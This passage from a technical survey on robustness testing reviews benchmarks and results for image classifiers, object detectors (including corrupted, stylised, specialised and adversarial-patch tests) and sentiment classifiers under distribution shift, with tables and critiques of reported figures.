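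The 0.46 figure probably understates the effect of more data, because the 36 models also differ in design and in the quality of their training images. Two comparisons in the study hold the network constant. A CLIP model's rate fell from 27.1% to 24.3% when its training data grew from 400 million to 2.5 billion images of the same kind. A BEiTv2 model's rate fell from 25.4% to 20.1% when its developers added the larger ImageNet collection. These drops correspond to 3.5 and 5 points per tenfold increase in data.

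Despite its title, the study applies the same patterns and colour shifts to every classifier instead of searching for changes that defeat a particular model. Its results should therefore be grouped with those of corruption and distribution-shift tests, and Zimmerli and colleagues leave gradient-based attacks to future work. Part of the benefit of more data also comes from training on images similar to the test images. Attack success fell most steeply on ImageNet-R, and web collections contain millions of drawings like those in that dataset. AdvXL is better evidence that scale helps against attacks that search for a model's weaknesses, and its developers combined the extra data with adversarial training.

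The geometric patterns can change a picture considerably while people still recognise it. Six people labelled pictures from ten easy classes, overlaid with one of the hardest patterns, and were right more than 93% of the time at every opacity. At the highest opacity, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 99.9% to 26.2%. Another ResNet-50, which Zimmerli and colleagues had trained on a simpler pattern, still scored 87.2%. This training also helped with patterns of other shapes and sizes, but much less when the colours were new.

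### Whether robustness carries over

OODRobustBench examines the same question on a much larger scale, with 706 models trained to resist changes within a pixel limit. Li, Wang and colleagues first attacked new images, staying within the limit each model had trained for. These included images altered by the 15 standard corruptions and images from newly collected CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets, among them ImageNet-A. They then attacked the standard test images with six unfamiliar attacks, including higher pixel limits, warping and recolouring.

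On the shifted images, robust accuracy was on average 18 points lower for CIFAR-10 models and 27 points lower for ImageNet models. Under the unfamiliar attacks, it was 18 and 22 points lower, respectively. The table shows four of the CIFAR-10 models.

| Training method | Clean | Clean, shifted images | Robust | Robust, shifted images | Robust, unfamiliar attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDM (many generated images) | 93.2 | 76.0 | 70.7 | 44.4 | 35.8 |
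| AS (two networks combined) | 95.2 | 79.0 | 69.5 | 43.3 | 46.7 |
| HE (altered training objective) | 85.1 | 66.9 | 53.8 | 32.4 | 46.2 |
| FBF (fast, cheap training) | 83.3 | 64.9 | 43.3 | 25.3 | 24.8 |

BDM's robust accuracy is 26 points lower on shifted images than on the standard test set, but its accuracy without an attack is lower too. On the standard test set, its robust accuracy is 76% of its clean accuracy. If that ratio held on shifted images, its robust accuracy there would be 57.7%, but it is only 44.4%. About half of the drop therefore comes from ordinary misclassification and the rest from greater vulnerability to attack.

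Li, Wang and colleagues also conclude that the most robust models lose the most. This is true in percentage points, since BDM's robust accuracy drops by an average of 31 points over the two kinds of test and FBF's by 18. But the proportional losses are almost the same, as both models keep about 57% of their original robust accuracy.

For most shifts, robust accuracy on the standard test set is a good predictor of robust accuracy on the shifted images. By extending the fitted lines, the researchers predicted that a model with perfect robust accuracy on the standard test set would reach only 66% on shifted CIFAR-10 images and 43% on shifted ImageNet images. These predictions rely on a long extrapolation, because no model is close to perfect. The trend also has exceptions, such as the method HAT, which lost 46 points under Gaussian noise when the average loss was 9.

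How well resistance to one attack carries over to another depends on how similar the attacks are. Models that resist attacks within one pixel limit tend to resist attacks within a larger one or an ℓ2 limit. AdvXL, trained only for the ℓ∞ limit, beat the previous best ℓ2 and ℓ1 results of such models by about 14 and 13 points, respectively. Resistance to recolouring also rose with resistance to pixel changes, but on CIFAR-10 resistance to warping was unrelated to resistance to pixel changes. A single ranking can miss such differences. HE, for example, came 70th under the usual limit but third once the unfamiliar attacks and shifted images were counted.

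The results of Taori and colleagues showed that adversarial training is also no substitute for the tests on new photographs. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) compared 55 ImageNet models and reports a trade-off between adversarial robustness and robustness to natural changes among models of the same design.

### What a credible report states

A robust accuracy is meaningless without the limit on the adversarial changes, including the kind of limit and the colour scale. Results at several limits are more useful than a result at one, because two models with equal accuracy at a limit of 4 may differ widely at 8. Anyone reporting a robust accuracy should also name the searches used to find the changes, with the number of steps and random starts, and give the number of images tested. With 1,000 images, a robust accuracy of 75% has a margin of error of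 2.7 points.

The tester then has to show that the search worked. Doubling the number of steps should barely change the result, and a search without gradients should not find many errors that gradient-based searches missed. At a limit of 128, an attacker can turn every picture into the same plain grey, so no classifier can do better than chance. If a CIFAR-10 model still scores 30% at that limit, the search has failed. A defence with unusual parts, such as rounding or random noise, also has to be tested with an adaptive attack designed by someone who knows how the defence works.

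Papers should report clean accuracy alongside every robust accuracy, both for the defended model and for the same network with ordinary training. Without the clean accuracy of the ordinarily trained network, a reader who sees that the defended model has a clean accuracy of 84% cannot tell whether the defence lowered it by 2 points or 10.

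## Testing object detectors outside COCO and PASCAL VOC

An object detector can fail in more ways than a classifier that gives each photograph one label, because it must determine how many objects there are, where each one is and what each one is. On a foggy street, it may miss a cyclist, draw a box around only the bicycle's front wheel, label the bicycle a motorcycle, or detect a pedestrian where there is only a bollard.

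### Different failures with the same score

Suppose three detectors look for 100 pedestrians in a set of street photographs:

- Detector A finds 60 of them, with almost perfect boxes and no false alarms.
- Detector B finds all 100 with almost perfect boxes, but at every level of confidence it adds two false alarms for every three pedestrians.
- Detector C finds all 100 without false alarms, but each of its boxes has an overlap (IoU) of only 0.77 with the annotated one.

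Detectors A, B and C all have an mAP of about 60 under COCO's rule. Detector A scores zero for each of the 40 people it misses. Detector B's precision is about 0.6 each time it finds another pedestrian. Detector C has a perfect score at six of the ten overlap thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.75, and zero at the other four. A braking system could probably work with C's boxes, but B would make it brake when no one is there, and A would leave 40 people undetected.

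TIDE, a tool that Daniel Bolya and colleagues released in 2020, sorts a detector's errors by type. A box with the right class that overlaps an object only loosely is a localisation error, and a well-placed box with the wrong class is a classification error. A box that barely overlaps any labelled object is a background error, and an object that no box accounts for is a miss. TIDE corrects one type of error at a time and measures how much the average precision rises.

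Borji (2022), in *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection*, used TIDE on two detectors of that period, EfficientDet and DetectoRS, both trained on COCO. On COCO's validation images, the four types of error were about equally important. On COCO_OI, a set of images of COCO's classes from the Open Images collection, background errors far outweighed the rest. Borji also drew boxes on ObjectNet's photographs of household objects in odd positions, for 29 classes that COCO shares, and called the result ObjectNet_D. EfficientDet's scores at single thresholds show how the failures differed:

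| Test set | mAP, COCO's rule | At IoU 0.5 | At IoU 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 51.2 | 70.4 | 55.1 |
| COCO_OI | 44.0 | 52.7 | 45.7 |
| ObjectNet_D | 23.9 | 41.6 | 24.5 |

Between COCO and COCO_OI, the score falls by 18 points at the lenient threshold (0.5) but by 9 at the strict one (0.75), so loose boxes cannot be the main cause of the drop. They account for more of the drop on ObjectNet_D, because the score at 0.75 is 59% of the score at 0.5, compared with 78% on COCO.

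Some of these errors may come from the labels. COCO has 7.4 labelled boxes per image and COCO_OI has 2.3. Each ObjectNet_D image has only one, although many show several objects. If a detector correctly finds an unlabelled chair, the detection counts as a background error. When similar objects stood close together in ObjectNet_D, Borji also tried to draw one box around the whole group, so a detector that boxes each object separately loses points for localisation. When background errors increase on a new dataset, checking a few hundred of the most confident ones can help show whether the detector is finding unlabelled objects or detecting objects that aren't there.

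### Corrupted images

COCO-C, which Claudio Michaelis and colleagues introduced in 2019, applies the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C to COCO's validation images at five severities and keeps the original bounding boxes. *GramLoop* (2026) still uses it, combined with COCO-P, a set of 17 further perturbations modelled on real conditions. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023) report in *COCO-O* that Faster R-CNN, a long-established baseline detector, loses 49.8% of its mAP on COCO-C.

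In *Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors*, Chhipa, De and colleagues (2024) tested three detectors that take class names as text prompts. The table gives the detectors' mAP at the mildest and most severe levels of six corruptions.

| Corruption | OWL-ViT | YOLO-World | Grounding DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 23.3 → 17.9 | 33.5 → 23.4 | 26.1 → 24.9 |
| Fog | 20.9 → 15.4 | 29.8 → 19.6 | 23.9 → 21.9 |
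| Gaussian noise | 22.4 → 4.6 | 28.2 → 2.1 | 21.8 → 12.7 |
| Zoom blur | 8.3 → 1.6 | 12.6 → 1.2 | 13.3 → 5.4 |
| Pixelation | 24.8 → 8.5 | 23.4 → 0.6 | 23.3 → 9.9 |
| JPEG compression | 27.3 → 13.0 | 24.9 → 2.6 | 24.3 → 14.3 |

YOLO-World leads on mild brightness, fog and noise, but Grounding DINO leads on all six corruptions at the highest severity. Zoom blur is by far the hardest corruption at the mildest level. One likely reason is that it blends enlarged copies of the image, which smears each object beyond its original box, so even a detector that recognises the object has trouble placing the box.

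These scores are probably too high, because Chhipa and colleagues prompted the detectors only with the classes present in each image, so the detectors could not report a class that was absent. *Roboflow100-VL* (Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of the size of this effect. On ODinW-13, a collection of 13 small detection datasets, the multimodal model Qwen2.5-VL had a published score of 43.1 with such prompts but scored 30.9 when the prompt named every class. Chhipa and colleagues also took Grounding DINO's clean COCO score of 48.4 from an earlier paper, so subtracting their scores on corrupted images from it would compare results from two different procedures.

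Wu (2025), in *Evaluating the Performance of Open-Vocabulary Object Detection in Low-quality Image*, prompted six detectors with all 80 class names. From the lowest of five noise levels to the highest, Detic's score fell from 21.4 to 8.5, while the largest OWLv2 model's fell only from 35.7 to 28.2. The scores on clean images are again doubtful, because a smaller OWLv2 model scored 31.2 on the original images and 36.9 on slightly brightened copies, a gain too large for brightening to explain. It is therefore safer to compare scores between levels of damage than to compare them with the clean scores.

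*Robust Onion* (Pathak, Karuppasamy et al., 2026) examines which part of a detector makes it robust. A detector's backbone network turns pixels into features, and its other parts place and label the boxes. Detectors with similar backbones kept a similar share of their score on clean images when the images were degraded, even if their other parts and training data differed. Under pixelation, one version of YOLO-World kept 22% of its score (45.4 to 10.1), while the largest GLEE model, which has a large transformer as its backbone, kept 84% (61.7 to 51.8). The amount of pretraining data was only weakly related to robustness.

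The choice of test images also affected the results. Under heavy pixelation, detectors kept about 60% of their score on ODinW-13, nearly twice the share they kept on COCO. Pathak and colleagues attribute the difference to the size and number of objects in the images. About 42% of COCO's objects measure at most 32 by 32 pixels, compared with 10% in ODinW-13, and half of ODinW-13's images contain a single object. Pixelation this heavy shrinks the image to a sixteenth of its width and height and enlarges it again, leaving a 32-by-32-pixel object with the detail of 2 by 2 pixels. A traffic camera that has to detect distant cars will therefore lose more accuracy to pixelation than an ODinW-13 score suggests.

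### Drawings, tattoos and bad weather

COCO-O tests detectors on new pictures of COCO's 80 classes rather than corrupted copies of COCO's own images. Mao and colleagues searched the internet for combinations such as "cartoon + dog + car", adding extra objects to the query, as COCO did, to avoid pictures of a single centred object. They labelled 26,624 objects in 6,782 images from six domains: bad weather, paintings, handicrafts such as toys and origami, cartoons, tattoos and sketches. They then ran more than 100 detectors on these images.

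Faster R-CNN fell from 37.4 on COCO to an average of 16.4 over the six domains, a loss of 56%. To separate robustness from general accuracy, Mao and colleagues adapted the effective robustness measure used for classifiers. They fitted a line to 11 older detectors and found a slope of 0.45, so for a detector f

effective robustness(f) = mAP on COCO-O − 0.45 × mAP on COCO

DETR, an early transformer-based detector, scores 42.0 on COCO and 17.1 on COCO-O. Its effective robustness is 17.1 − 0.45 × 42.0 = −1.8, so it does slightly worse than the trend predicts. The table lists the effective robustness of six detectors, calculated with the same formula.

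| Detector | COCO | COCO-O | Predicted COCO-O | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 backbone | 37.4 | 16.4 | 16.8 | −0.4 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 backbone | 39.4 | 19.1 | 17.7 | +1.4 |
| Faster R-CNN, PVTv2 backbone (a transformer) | 45.6 | 24.9 | 20.5 | +4.4 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 with NAS-FPN | 38.0 | 15.1 | 17.1 | −2.0 |
| DETR | 42.0 | 17.1 | 18.9 | −1.8 |
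| Deformable DETR | 44.5 | 18.5 | 20.0 | −1.5 |

A better backbone helped more than any change to the later parts of the detector, which agrees with what Pathak and colleagues found on degraded images. NAS-FPN, a new way of combining features from different scales, raised the COCO score slightly but lowered the COCO-O score.

Mao and colleagues conclude that DETR's design does not help robustness and may reduce it. They suspect its method of finding objects, which relies on search patterns learned from the training data where older detectors start from boxes that people designed, but they leave the cause open. The scores for the separate domains suggest a narrower conclusion:

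| Detector | COCO | Weather | Paintings | Handicrafts | Cartoons | Tattoos | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 37.4 | 25.1 | 23.3 | 16.3 | 13.9 | 10.1 | 9.8 |
| DETR | 42.0 | 30.0 | 23.9 | 15.7 | 12.3 | 11.6 | 9.0 |
| DETR's lead | 4.6 | 4.9 | 0.6 | −0.6 | −1.6 | 1.5 | −0.8 |

DETR keeps its full lead over this version of Faster R-CNN in bad weather and loses it mainly on paintings, handicrafts, cartoons and sketches. The average would mislead someone choosing between the two for an outdoor camera, because weather counts for only one sixth of it.

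Training methods affected detectors much as they affect classifiers. Repainting the training images in other styles raised Faster R-CNN's COCO-O score from 16.4 to 20.4 but lowered its COCO score by 0.7 points. Four of COCO-O's six domains are artworks or drawings of some kind, so part of this gain probably comes from their resemblance to the repainted images. Adversarial training lowered another detector's score from 42.0 to 31.0 on COCO and from 18.7 to 13.7 on COCO-O. Its effective robustness barely changed, because its COCO-O score fell about as much as the drop on COCO would predict.

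### Open-vocabulary detectors on COCO-O

Among the 53 strongest detectors that Mao and colleagues tested in 2023, those pretrained on large datasets did best. ViTDet-H, the most robust one trained only on COCO and ImageNet-1k, had an effective robustness of 7.9 and was not in the top ten. Many newer detectors score well above 7.9. *WeDetect* (Fu, Su and colleagues, 2025) lists scores for open-vocabulary detectors, and the table adds their effective robustness.

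| Detector | COCO | COCO-O | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLIP, small | 46.1 | 29.0 | +8.3 |
| YOLO-World-L | 44.9 | 32.5 | +12.3 |
| MM-Grounding-DINO, small | 50.4 | 34.0 | +11.3 |
| Grounding DINO, small | 48.4 | 37.6 | +15.8 |
| WeDetect-Tiny | 44.9 | 38.6 | +18.4 |
| WeDetect-Large | 54.5 | 47.0 | +22.5 |
| DetCLIPv3, large | 48.5 | 48.8 | +27.0 |
| LLMDet, large | 59.2 | 53.2 | +26.6 |

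YOLO-World-L and WeDetect-Tiny have the same COCO score and run at similar speeds, but WeDetect-Tiny is 6.1 points better on COCO-O.

Effective robustness overstates how robust some of these detectors are. The line comes from detectors trained on COCO, which have learned COCO's labelling conventions as well as its objects. Most of the detectors in the table were not trained on COCO (LLMDet is an exception), and this probably lowers their COCO scores. But the correction is small. If training on COCO raised WeDetect-Tiny's COCO score by 10 points and left its COCO-O score unchanged, its effective robustness would still be 13.9. Detectors trained partly on COCO, such as the compact one in *RT-DETR-World* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), don't need this correction.

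More importantly, large training collections contain drawings. WeDetect's training images come partly from LAION, so cartoons and sketches are hardly out-of-distribution for it. Chhipa and colleagues give scores by domain for two of the detectors, again with prompts that named only the classes present. Grounding DINO scored 44.9 on sketches and 33.7 in bad weather, the reverse of the usual order. YOLO-World scored 15.0 on sketches and 37.9 in bad weather. Grounding DINO leads by 18 points on the six-domain average, but YOLO-World would be the better choice for rain and snow. Papers that report only the average omit the bad-weather score, which the operator of an outdoor camera needs.

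### Specialised images

COCO-O changes how familiar objects look, but many users need to detect things that COCO has no class for, such as defects on a production line or structures in a medical scan. Robicheaux and colleagues assembled Roboflow100-VL from 100 public datasets of this kind, with 164,149 images and 564 classes. They spent 1,693 hours labelling, checking and preparing the data. Some class names are acronyms or scientific terms, and others depend on context, such as "block" and "set" in volleyball.

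| Model and preparation | All 100 datasets | Plants and animals | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B, class names only | 5.4 | 10.1 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, class names only | 13.3 | 22.4 | 3.5 |
| Grounding DINO, class names only | 15.7 | 28.2 | 2.1 |
| Grounding DINO, trained on ten examples per class | 33.3 | 40.8 | 17.9 |
| YOLOv8m, trained on each full dataset | 56.4 | 54.3 | 48.5 |
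| LW-DETR, medium, trained on each full dataset | 59.4 | 57.0 | 52.5 |

Grounding DINO scores 49.2 on ODinW-13, which comes from the same website, so its score of 15.7 here reflects the unusual classes chosen. Small detectors with ordinary training reach 55 to 59, so the images are not too hard for detectors. Ten examples per class more than doubled Grounding DINO's score, and the winning team in a 2025 competition on 20 of the datasets reached 50.1 with ten examples. Much of the zero-shot failure therefore seems to come from class names whose intended meaning the model has not learned. For example, a model that has never seen the label "DIP" in this setting cannot identify which finger joint to box.

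The scoring also puts multimodal models at a disadvantage. These models often give no confidence for their boxes, so Robicheaux and colleagues assigned every such box a confidence of 1.0, which prevents wrong boxes from ranking below right ones. The prompt also affected the scores. Gemini scored 13.3 when asked for all classes at once and 8.6 when asked for one at a time, while Qwen2.5-VL did better one class at a time. Gemini's scores had improved from version to version, so multimodal models released since then may do considerably better.

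### Whether newer detectors overfit COCO

Robicheaux and colleagues also trained three sizes of two YOLO versions on each of the 100 datasets. YOLOv11, the newer version, scores higher on COCO but has almost no advantage on Roboflow100-VL.

| Size | COCO: YOLOv8 | COCO: YOLOv11 | Roboflow100-VL: YOLOv8 | Roboflow100-VL: YOLOv11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 37.4 | 39.4 | 54.9 | 55.3 |
| Small | 45.0 | 46.9 | 56.2 | 56.2 |
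| Medium | 50.3 | 51.5 | 56.4 | 56.5 |

They suggest that newer YOLO models may be overfitting to COCO. They trained every model on each new dataset, so the overfitting would lie mainly in design choices that developers kept because those choices raised the COCO score.

The same table suggests a simpler explanation, that the scores of YOLO models differ less on Roboflow100-VL than on COCO, whatever the source of the improvement. Going from the nano to the medium YOLOv8 adds 12.9 points on COCO and 1.5 on Roboflow100-VL, or 0.12 points for every COCO point. Going from YOLOv8 to YOLOv11 adds 5.1 points on COCO and 0.5 on Roboflow100-VL, summed over the three sizes, or 0.10 for every COCO point. Improvements from the new version thus carry over about as well as improvements from a larger network, and enlarging a network is not a way of tailoring it to COCO. Chance also matters for differences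 this small. When Robicheaux and colleagues ran a related experiment with few training examples ten times, the average over all datasets had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3 points.

A general ceiling on scores does not explain the compression, because LW-DETR reaches 58.0 in its small version and 59.4 in its medium one. A two-point gain on COCO is therefore a poor reason to replace a detector that works on other images, as Robicheaux and colleagues advise, even if detectors have not overfitted to COCO. The evidence of overfitting would be stronger if a new version of a detector gained less on other datasets than a larger model of the old version with the same COCO score.

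The choice of scoring software can outweigh all of these differences. Ultralytics, the package used to train the YOLO models, calculates the area under the precision-recall curve differently from pycocotools, the usual program for COCO. On Roboflow100-VL, the medium YOLOv8 scores 59.8 with Ultralytics but 56.4 with pycocotools. A paper that compared the Ultralytics score for YOLOv8 with the pycocotools score for LW-DETR, which is 59.4, would wrongly rank YOLOv8 higher.

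### Changes in appearance, class names and labelling rules

Testing a detector on another dataset changes how the images look, and usually the class names and the rules for drawing boxes too. For instance, a detector trained on COCO labels a cyclist "person", which is scored as an error on street scenes where the correct label is "rider".

In *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity*, Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the effect of class names separately. They trained the same kind of Faster R-CNN on four datasets and tested each detector on all four. COCO and Objects365 show many kinds of everyday scenes, while Cityscapes and BDD100K show streets filmed from cars. In the main comparison, they scored only the classes that the training and test datasets share by name.

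| Trained on | Tested on COCO | Objects365 | Cityscapes | BDD100K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 37.6 | 4.6 | 20.6 | 13.1 |
| Objects365 | 28.6 | 19.8 | 26.8 | 10.3 |
| Cityscapes | 1.5 | 2.0 | 40.2 | 2.5 |
| BDD100K | 1.9 | 10.2 | 27.5 | 29.8 |

The paper's discussion often reverses the direction of these results and describes Cityscapes as the training set that transfers best. The direction given in the table's headings is more plausible, since a detector trained only on street scenes should do badly on COCO's images of kitchens and animals.

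In a second round of scoring, Chakraborty and colleagues kept the predicted boxes but replaced each predicted class name with the most similar name in the target dataset, according to CLIP. Every transfer score improved, but only by 1.2 to 3.6 points. The score of the detector trained on COCO rose from 20.6 to 23.5 on Cityscapes, and that of the detector trained on Cityscapes rose from 1.5 to 3.0 on COCO.

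Differences in class names explain little of the loss in this experiment. The clearest evidence is from the two driving datasets, since BDD100K has all eight Cityscapes classes and only two more. On BDD100K, the detector trained on Cityscapes scores 2.5, while the one trained on BDD100K scores 29.8. The gap is much smaller on Cityscapes, where the detector trained on BDD100K scores 27.5 and the one trained on Cityscapes scores 40.2. BDD100K includes night, rain and snow, so it covers more of the conditions in Cityscapes than Cityscapes covers of those in BDD100K. Cityscapes is also smaller, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of dataset size.

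Neither scoring method accounts for differences in labelling rules. Two datasets can both have a class called "car" but follow different rules on whether to box a car that is 15 pixels high or mostly hidden behind a bus. The relabelling of COCO showed that such differences can lower a detector's score by four or five points on identical photographs, which is more than any gain here from matching class names. The gap that remains after the names are matched therefore reflects both appearance and labelling rules, and Chakraborty and colleagues go too far when they attribute the hardest cases to appearance alone.

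A tester can separate the causes by changing one thing at a time. Suppose a detector trained on COCO scores 38 on COCO and 21 on a warehouse's own images:

1. The tester writes down by hand which class names correspond, merges those that one dataset splits, and scores again. The result is 24, so names cost 3 points.
2. Annotators relabel the warehouse images by COCO's rules for small, hidden and grouped objects. The score rises to 28, so labelling rules cost 4 points.
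3. The tester trains the same kind of detector on other warehouse images labelled by the same rules. It scores 34 on the test images, so 6 points of the remaining loss come from unfamiliar images.

The last 4 points, between 34 and 38, reflect how hard the warehouse images are for this kind of detector, provided that the two training sets are of similar size. More training on warehouse images can recover the 6 points. Recovering the 7 points for names and rules requires a better list of classes and clearer instructions, and a more robust detector would not recover them.

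If relabelling is too expensive, scoring the boxes without regard to class is a useful shortcut. If the detector still finds most objects but its score drops when class labels are counted, the problem is with the classes. If it no longer finds the objects, the problem is with their appearance or with the rules for which objects to box.

### Patches worn by a person

COCO-C and COCO-O contain no deliberate attacks. Researchers often study attacks on detectors that use patches, which are printed patterns that someone could wear or attach to an object, because a patch works without access to the camera's files. In October 2026, Liang, Luo and Yuan compared six detectors and five multimodal models small enough for cameras and robots in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*. They had full access to each model and made a separate patch for it. They added the patches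 to the images digitally instead of printing them, so the results don't measure how often patches on real clothing would make the models fail.

Because any square on someone's chest hides part of the person, Liang and colleagues counted only images in which the model still located the person behind a plain grey square the size of the patch. They measured how often the patch made the model fail on these images and sorted the failures into three types: no box at all, a box on the patch, and a box that matched neither the patch nor the person. The original scenes were photographs of single people, mostly from COCO and PASCAL VOC. To test a distribution shift, they used 999 street images from Waymo's driving dataset, which had played no part in making the patches. The table gives the percentage of counted images with each type of failure for four of the models.

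| Model | Original: no box | Original: on patch | Original: elsewhere | Driving: no box | Driving: on patch | Driving: elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 72.8 | 0.0 | 5.5 | 81.5 | 0.0 | 4.6 |
| Grounding DINO, Tiny | 49.4 | 3.4 | 10.8 | 8.8 | 16.6 | 36.7 |
| InternVL3-2B (multimodal) | 56.7 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 1.3 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B (multimodal) | 0.0 | 1.5 | 18.7 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 38.8 |

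In the original scenes, total failure rates ranged from 18% to 78% for the detectors and from 9% to 58% for the multimodal models, so replacing a detector with a multimodal model does not guarantee better protection. In the driving scenes, some models failed more often and others less often. When they failed, the YOLO models still mostly returned no box, but Grounding DINO and InternVL3 now mostly returned a box in the wrong place.

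Liang and colleagues consider misplaced boxes more dangerous than missing ones, because the rest of the system receives what looks like a normal detection. The argument is convincing for a robot instructed to follow a particular person, which would detect that the box had vanished. But for a car, a missing box looks the same as an empty road, while a box slightly to one side of a pedestrian might at least make it slow down.

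Part of the change may also come from how large the people appear in the images. A box counts as "elsewhere" even if it covers nearly half of the person, so a small error in its position can be enough when a pedestrian is far away. Without a patch, InternVL3 located only 27.6% of the people in the driving images, and its results there come from 305 of the 999 images. Liang and colleagues could test this explanation by reporting how far the misplaced boxes were from the person.

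Prompt wording also mattered. With the same patch, MiniCPM-V failed on 9% of the original scenes under one prompt and on 43% under another that asked for the same thing. Testers should therefore try several prompts and report both the average and the worst result. They should also include scenes without people, because none of Qwen3-VL's failures came from returning no box, and a model that always returns a box could not be used to tell whether anyone is there.

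## Testing sentiment classifiers on other kinds of text

The best sentiment classifiers label about 97% of reviews correctly when the only choices are positive and negative. To measure how well a classifier works on unfamiliar text, researchers usually train it on one dataset and test it on another. The second dataset is often also a collection of reviews, in which case accuracy barely changes. Accuracy can fall by 40 points on tweets or single sentences, but the source of the text is only one of several things that change in such a test.

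### How similar the datasets are

Yuan and colleagues thought the usual pairs of datasets were too similar to test robustness, so they built BOSS, a benchmark for language models under distribution shift. For its sentiment part they considered seven datasets: IMDb, SST, Yelp, Amazon, a second Amazon collection called DSC, tweets from the SemEval competition, and DynaSent. Potts, Wu and colleagues (2020) built DynaSent from short sentences chosen or written to mislead an earlier classifier.

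To measure similarity, Yuan and colleagues used SimCSE, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers (a vector) so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. They averaged the vectors of each dataset and compared the averages, m:

similarity(A, B) = 100 × (m_A · m_B) / (‖m_A‖ × ‖m_B‖)

IMDb and SST scored 84.6, the third-highest figure among the 21 pairs. Many earlier papers had trained on one and tested on the other.

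In BOSS, the training set should be large and varied. Yuan and colleagues ruled out IMDb and DSC because they have only two classes, and SST and SemEval because they have fewer than 10,000 examples per class. They chose Amazon over Yelp because Amazon's reviews are more varied. The test sets should come from different sources, with at most one from each, and should have low similarity to the training set. Among the remaining candidates, Yuan and colleagues preferred the dataset on which T5-large, a language model from 2019, lost the most accuracy after being trained on Amazon. They chose SST, SemEval and DynaSent as the test sets.

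| Test data | Similarity to Amazon | Average words | Classes | Source of the label | Accuracy of T5-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 100 | 55 | 3 | Reviewer's stars | 90.9 |
| DSC | 86.0 | 130 | 2 | Reviewer's stars | 95.6 |
| IMDb | 36.7 | 229 | 2 | Reviewer's stars | 92.7 |
| Yelp | 49.2 | 132 | 3 | Reviewer's stars | 89.3 |
| SST | 33.7 | 19 | 3 | Readers | 75.2 |
| SemEval tweets | 24.7 | 20 | 3 | Readers | 49.9 |
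| DynaSent | 57.3 | 14 | 3 | Readers | 47.4 |

Similarity is a poor guide to accuracy here. DynaSent is more similar to Amazon than IMDb is, yet T5-large scores 45 points lower on it. DynaSent and Yelp are the most similar pair, at 89.0, because DynaSent's sentences come largely from Yelp reviews, yet T5-large's scores on them differ by 42 points. The averages probably reflect what the texts are about, such as films or restaurants, but not how hard their sentiment is to judge. The similarity rule also had little effect on which datasets were chosen. SST is only 3 points less similar to Amazon than IMDb is, and Yuan and colleagues left out Yelp even though DynaSent is more similar to Amazon than Yelp is.

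In the table, T5-large scores 89% or more on whole reviews labelled by the reviewer's own star rating, and 75% or less on short texts labelled by other people. The two groups differ in both text length and labelling rules, so we cannot separate the effects of each from these seven scores.

### Transfers between reviews that cost little

Two-class tests help separate them. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) collected the pairs of training and test data used in 177 papers, and fine-tuned 19 language models of 60 million to 13 billion parameters on them. For each pair, the table gives the result of the model with the smallest drop, so these are best cases. The similarity scores are Yuan and colleagues' figures for their own versions of the datasets.

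| Trained on | Tested on | Similarity | Standard test set | Other dataset | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Yelp | 19.4 | 96.0 | 97.5 | +1.5 |
| SST-2 | Amazon | 33.7 | 96.0 | 95.7 | −0.3 |
| SST-2 | IMDb | 84.6 | 96.0 | 95.3 | −0.7 |
| IMDb | Amazon | 36.7 | 92.4 | 94.9 | +2.5 |
| IMDb | Yelp | 39.9 | 89.1 | 91.0 | +1.9 |
| IMDb | SST-2 | 84.6 | 91.4 | 91.1 | −0.3 |
| Yelp | IMDb | 39.9 | 98.6 | 94.8 | −3.8 |
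| Yelp | SST-2 | 19.4 | 97.0 | 93.0 | −4.0 |
| IMDb | Tweets | 47.0 | 89.1 | 81.3 | −7.8 |

Similarity between the datasets does not fully explain why these transfers are easy. No pair has a lower similarity score than SST-2 and Yelp, yet accuracy rises when a classifier trained on SST-2 is tested on Yelp. IMDb is more similar to the tweets than to Yelp or Amazon, yet accuracy falls most on the tweets. In the easy pairs, both datasets consist of reviews. People write reviews to judge something, and "excellent" or "a waste of money" means much the same about a kettle as about a film. A tweet may mention a product without judging it, or judge it in slang.

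The table also shows that text length can explain only part of the drop in scores. Yelp reviews are about seven times as long as SST's sentences, but moving from Yelp to SST-2 lowers the score by only 4 points with two classes. With three classes, moving from Amazon to SST lowers T5-large's score by 16 points.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that pairs like these are no longer very useful for studying robustness, since at least one model scores above 90% on them and loses no more than 3 points. Their conclusion is fair for reviews. One of the pairs they list was always a weak test, because models are trained on SST-2 and tested on the Rotten Tomatoes sentences that SST reuses, so they may have seen some of the test items in training.

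Tweets are still hard to classify, especially for a model that learns from a few examples in its prompt. When Gupta and colleagues gave Mistral-7B examples from IMDb, it scored 95.1% on IMDb, 97.5% on Yelp and 95.9% on Amazon, but 70.6% on tweets.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *GLUE-X*, also found that sentiment classifiers transferred easily, and they tested people for comparison. They trained 19 models on SST-2 and averaged each model's accuracy over IMDb, Yelp, Amazon and Flipkart, an Indian online shop. Seven models beat the human average of 92.4%, and the best reached 94.7%. People probably lost points where a customer's star rating did not match the text, so outscoring them partly reflects skill at guessing ratings.

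A model can be accurate on new reviews without relying on the words a person would point to. Yang and colleagues had annotators mark the words that supported each label and compared them with the words that most affected the models' predictions. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap was between 11 and 21. RoBERTa-large had the lowest overlap, although it was more accurate than people.

### What "neutral" means

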